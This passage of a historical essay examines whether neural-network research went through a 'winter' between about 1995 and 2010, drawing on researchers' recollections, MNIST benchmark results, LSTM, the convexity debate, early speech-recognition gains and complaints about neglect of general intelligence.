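The search terms match papers that used neural networks as well as papers that studied them. An engineer who in 2002 trained a standard network to predict river levels would probably have put "artificial neural network" in the abstract, and that paper would count as much as one that introduced a new training method.

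### What participants remember

Cardon and colleagues also interviewed three French computer scientists who took part in the later revival. One, a vision researcher, said that neural networks "went through a colossal winter" and that only five laboratories in the world knew how to train them. He recalled that when Yann LeCun visited his laboratory, people had to make an effort to eat with LeCun, and that the main vision conference kept rejecting LeCun's papers. Cardon and colleagues date this winter from 1995 to 2007.

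These memories of an unpopular group come from people who later saw it succeed, and some of the details are wrong. The same researcher said that the best conventional entry in the 2012 ImageNet contest had an error rate of 27.03%, but the actual figure was 26.2%. Cardon and colleagues write that Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio got their only support from CIFAR, but its programme began in 2004, and LeCun spent the late 1990s at AT&T's laboratories.

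Statements from the time are more reliable, and they support the main point. In 2003 the Microsoft researchers Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* that neural networks had been extremely popular in the early 1990s but had "fallen out of favor in research in the last 5 years". They added that this was visible even at NIPS, which had begun as a neural-network meeting. The organisers of the 2000 conference had noticed that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely than others to be accepted, while papers on support vector machines or Bayesian networks were more likely.

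Simard and colleagues give no figures, and the pattern doesn't prove that reviewers were biased, because the neural-network papers may have been worse. But John Platt, a co-author, had invented a standard way of training support vector machines, a rival method, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the neglect of neural networks.

The citation counts and the memories can both be right, because scientists and engineers in many fields kept applying neural networks while the conferences where new learning methods were presented mostly covered other topics. Research on neural networks therefore had something like a winter from about 1998, which began to ease after 2006. This is the best evidence from the period for a winter in a subfield that later mattered.

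### Convolutional networks and the digit test

The small group that carried on got good results. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described the convolutional network behind the cheque reader. In such a network, many units check for the same small pattern in different parts of an image.

In the version that Simard and colleagues built in 2003, the image has 29 × 29 = 841 pixels. The first layer contains five grids of 13 × 13 = 169 units, and each unit takes input from a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. All the units in a grid share the same 25 weights. If each unit had its own weight for every pixel, one grid would need about 142,000 weights. Because the weights are shared, the network needs fewer training examples, and if it learns to detect a stroke in one corner, it can detect the same stroke anywhere.

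Researchers compared methods on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 examples for training and 10,000 for testing. These are some of the results that Simard and colleagues list:

| Method | Year | Error | Mistakes in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's convolutional network | 1998 | 0.8% | 80 |
| Support vector machine with altered copies of its examples | 2002 | 0.6% | 60 |
| Ordinary two-layer network | 2003 | 1.6% | 160 |
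| The same kind of network with elastic distortions | 2003 | 0.7% | 70 |
| Convolutional network with elastic distortions | 2003 | 0.4% | 40 |

Elastic distortions are extra training images made by randomly bending each digit to imitate the small wobbles of a writer's hand. They removed more than half of the ordinary network's errors, so extra data helped at least as much as the convolutional design. Computers had also become about 30 times faster in eight years, so the Microsoft team could go through the training images hundreds of times.

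LeCun's group had also reached a 0.7% error rate in 1998 by boosting a similar network. Support vector machines therefore took the lead in 2002 by misclassifying about 10 fewer digits out of 10,000, so the scores supported choosing them that year. In 2003 a neural network misclassified about 20 fewer than the support vector machines had. That result should have made people reconsider neural networks, but few did.

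### Why researchers preferred other methods

The usual objection was that training a neural network is not a convex problem. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are. A loss function L is convex if, for any two sets of weights a and b,

L(halfway between a and b) ≤ ½ L(a) + ½ L(b)

Support vector machines have a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl, so a method that always goes downhill ends at the lowest point.

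A neural network's training error can have more than one minimum. Suppose a trained network has two hidden units, one that detects loops and one that detects straight strokes. Swapping the two units gives a second network with different weights and exactly the same answers. Averaging the two networks' weights gives a third with two identical units, each detecting a mixture of loops and strokes, and its error will usually be higher. Training may also stop at a worse minimum than these two.

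A pioneer of deep learning in France told Cardon and colleagues that reviewers rejected papers year after year because the networks were "not convex". In 2007, after NIPS turned down their papers, LeCun's group held a rival meeting at a hotel in Vancouver and drove people there. In his talk, "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?", LeCun argued that if a method works without a theoretical guarantee, the theory needs to change. Later experience supports him, because large networks trained from different starting points usually perform about equally well.

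Support vector machines still had practical advantages in 2001. Because their training problem was convex, they gave the same answer every time, whereas neural networks took skill to train. Simard and colleagues wrote that people thought training neural networks required "arcane black magic", and that convolutional networks were unpopular with engineers because they were hard to program. Much of their paper explains how to write and check the code.

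The small datasets of the time also suited the rivals of neural networks. LeCun's early work used 9,298 digits, and some photograph collections had only 15 to 30 training pictures per category. Support vector machines do well with little data, while deep networks improve most with large amounts. The vision researcher recalled, probably correctly, that LeCun's ten-layer network did no better than existing methods. By the same account, LeCun blamed the lack of data, and he was probably right too.

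### From long short-term memory to the speech work of 2009

A recurrent network reads sequences such as text, speech and handwriting one step at a time, passing its internal state from each step to the next. During training, an error signal travels back through the same steps. If each step multiplies the signal by 0.9, only 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, of it is left after 100 steps, so the network can't learn that something at the start of a sentence mattered at the end.

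In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published long short-term memory, which gives the network cells that can hold a value without fading. The usual form, with an addition from 2000, updates each cell as follows:

new memory = keep × old memory + write × new information

The network learns to set "keep" and "write" to values between 0 and 1 at every step. For example, it can remember that a bracket is open by holding "keep" near 1 and "write" near 0 until the bracket closes. The original version could already link events more than 1,000 steps apart.

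Convincing results on a practical task took another twelve years. In 2009 Alex Graves, Schmidhuber and colleagues reported that their network correctly read 79.7% of words written on an electronic whiteboard, compared with 65.0% for a system based on hidden Markov models. On scanned pages it read 74.1%, compared with 64.5%. It made 42% fewer errors than the older system on the whiteboard and 27% fewer on scanned pages. Related networks won three handwriting contests that year. The 1997 paper was among the ten works scientists cited most in 2023.

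In 2003, Bengio's group reported that a neural network was clearly better than the standard statistical method at predicting the next word of a text. But training it on five passes through 14 million words took 40 processors about three weeks. The standard method only had to count short word sequences, so most people had little reason to switch.

In 2006, Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh showed how to train a network with many layers by training one layer at a time. The first layer learned to model images of handwritten digits without labels, the second learned to model the output of the first, and so on. They then adjusted the whole network to name the digits. The network misclassified 1.25% of the MNIST test images, compared with 1.4% for a support vector machine, when neither method had built-in knowledge of images. The improvement was small, and Simard and colleagues had already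 reached 0.4% with a convolutional network trained on distorted copies of the images. Researchers later found that they could skip the layer-by-layer stage if they had enough labelled data. The main effect of the 2006 work was probably to persuade people that deep networks could be trained at all.

Neural networks revived first in speech recognition, before the supposed winter ended. In 2009 two of Hinton's students, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl, used this kind of training on a standard collection of spoken sentences and got 23.0% of the speech sounds wrong, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier result, from 1998. Hinton started a summer project at Microsoft the same year. Haigh, drawing on the journalist Cade Metz, reports that within months Hinton and two graduate students matched a system the company had worked on for more than ten years.

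### The complaint about general intelligence

In 2003 Minsky told an audience at Boston University that "AI has been brain-dead since the 1970s". He accused researchers of giving up on building a machine that could think for itself, and complained that graduate students were spending three years soldering robots instead of making them smart. Rodney Brooks, who then ran the laboratory Minsky had co-founded at MIT, said the criticism might have been aimed at him.

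Brooks himself had made a similar complaint in 1991, when he wrote that nobody talked about replicating the whole of human intelligence any more and that he saw "a retreat into specialized subproblems". According to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence tragedies*, Push Singh, a young researcher who worked under Minsky, called for a return to building whole intelligent systems in his 1996 paper "Why AI Failed".

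Nils Nilsson of Stanford was more hopeful at first. The abstract of his AI Magazine article *Eye on the Prize* (1995) described a shift from general problem solvers to "performance programs" with narrow skills. He thought the field was about to turn back toward general programs, which would use the narrow ones as tools, much as people do. Ten years later he was still arguing for general systems that people could teach, which suggests that the turn he had predicted had not happened. He proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". According to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), a program would pass if it could at least potentially automate economically important jobs.

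Researchers with very different ideas about intelligence agreed on this point, which is good evidence that few people were working directly on the original goal. But the dates do not fit a winter from 1995 to 2010, because Brooks made his remark before 1995 and Minsky's complaint covers the whole expert-systems boom. Minsky disliked expert systems because their builders had to start again for each new problem, so the systems never accumulated any common sense. By his standard, the 1980s were as much of a winter as the 1990s. He was also defending his own subject, since he had spent much of his career on common-sense reasoning.

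Other researchers disagreed, telling Baard that AI had made progress. Stuart Russell called the previous 15 years "a very exciting time for AI". Tom Mitchell, then president of AAAI, pointed to systems that found subtle patterns in huge amounts of data. He still wanted an "integrated, autonomous intelligent agent" and thought the question was which research strategy would lead to one. Brooks (2018) later wrote in a blog post that human-level intelligence had attracted most researchers to the field for sixty years, and that they had not reached it because it was very hard.

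The main argument for narrow work is that people can tell whether it is improving. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article about what had worked in the field, Hayes-Roth (1997) wrote that a field should be able to show incremental progress, though not every week. A speech group could measure its progress every year, but Cyc had no widely accepted test of how close it was to common sense, so nobody could easily tell whether another 100,000 rules had helped.

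Later events support this argument in one important case. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM trained programs to predict the next word because doing so helped them transcribe speech, and Bengio's 2003 network was trained on the same task. Modern chatbots begin their training in the same way, on vastly more text. A narrow task with a clear score therefore led to some of the most general programs yet built. Not every narrow task leads to general programs, as Deep Blue's chess chips showed.

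### Hindsight and the neural-network revival

Neural networks succeeded late partly because they needed better computers. More researchers could not have shortened that wait much, so the field did not simply waste a decade. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues, working with Schmidhuber in Switzerland, used graphics chips to train large ordinary networks that made only 35 mistakes on the MNIST test. They used the standard training algorithm of the 1980s, added distorted copies of the training images, and did not train the networks layer by layer first. They credited the result to the size of the networks, the extra images and the speed of the graphics chips.

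Slow computers were not an absolute barrier, however. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, trained for five or six days on two graphics chips. Going by peak speeds, those chips were about 400 times as fast as a good desktop processor of 2001, so one such processor would have needed about six years. A few hundred might have finished in weeks if somebody had worked out how to divide the job among them. The lack of labelled photographs was harder to get around, because few funders in 2001 would have paid for a million of them to test a method with no clear lead over its rivals. Some of the delay was probably avoidable, since anyone could have followed up the digit results of 2003, but the avoidable part seems more likely to have been a few years than a decade.

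It is also unfair to judge the period by neural networks, the one neglected method that later succeeded. Genetic algorithms, artificial life and Cyc also had committed supporters who expected to be proved right, and mostly they have not been. A funder in 2000 who wanted to back an unfashionable idea had no reliable way to tell that neural networks would do better than the others.

In 1999 the National Research Council argued that funders should support competing approaches to AI, including some outside the mainstream, because nobody could have predicted that statistical methods would beat traditional AI at speech recognition. Conferences in the next decade did a poor job of supporting such approaches, if the accounts of rejected papers are right. But a few laboratories in Canada, Switzerland and the United States kept working on neural networks, and by 2009 they had the methods that speech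 and vision researchers would soon adopt.
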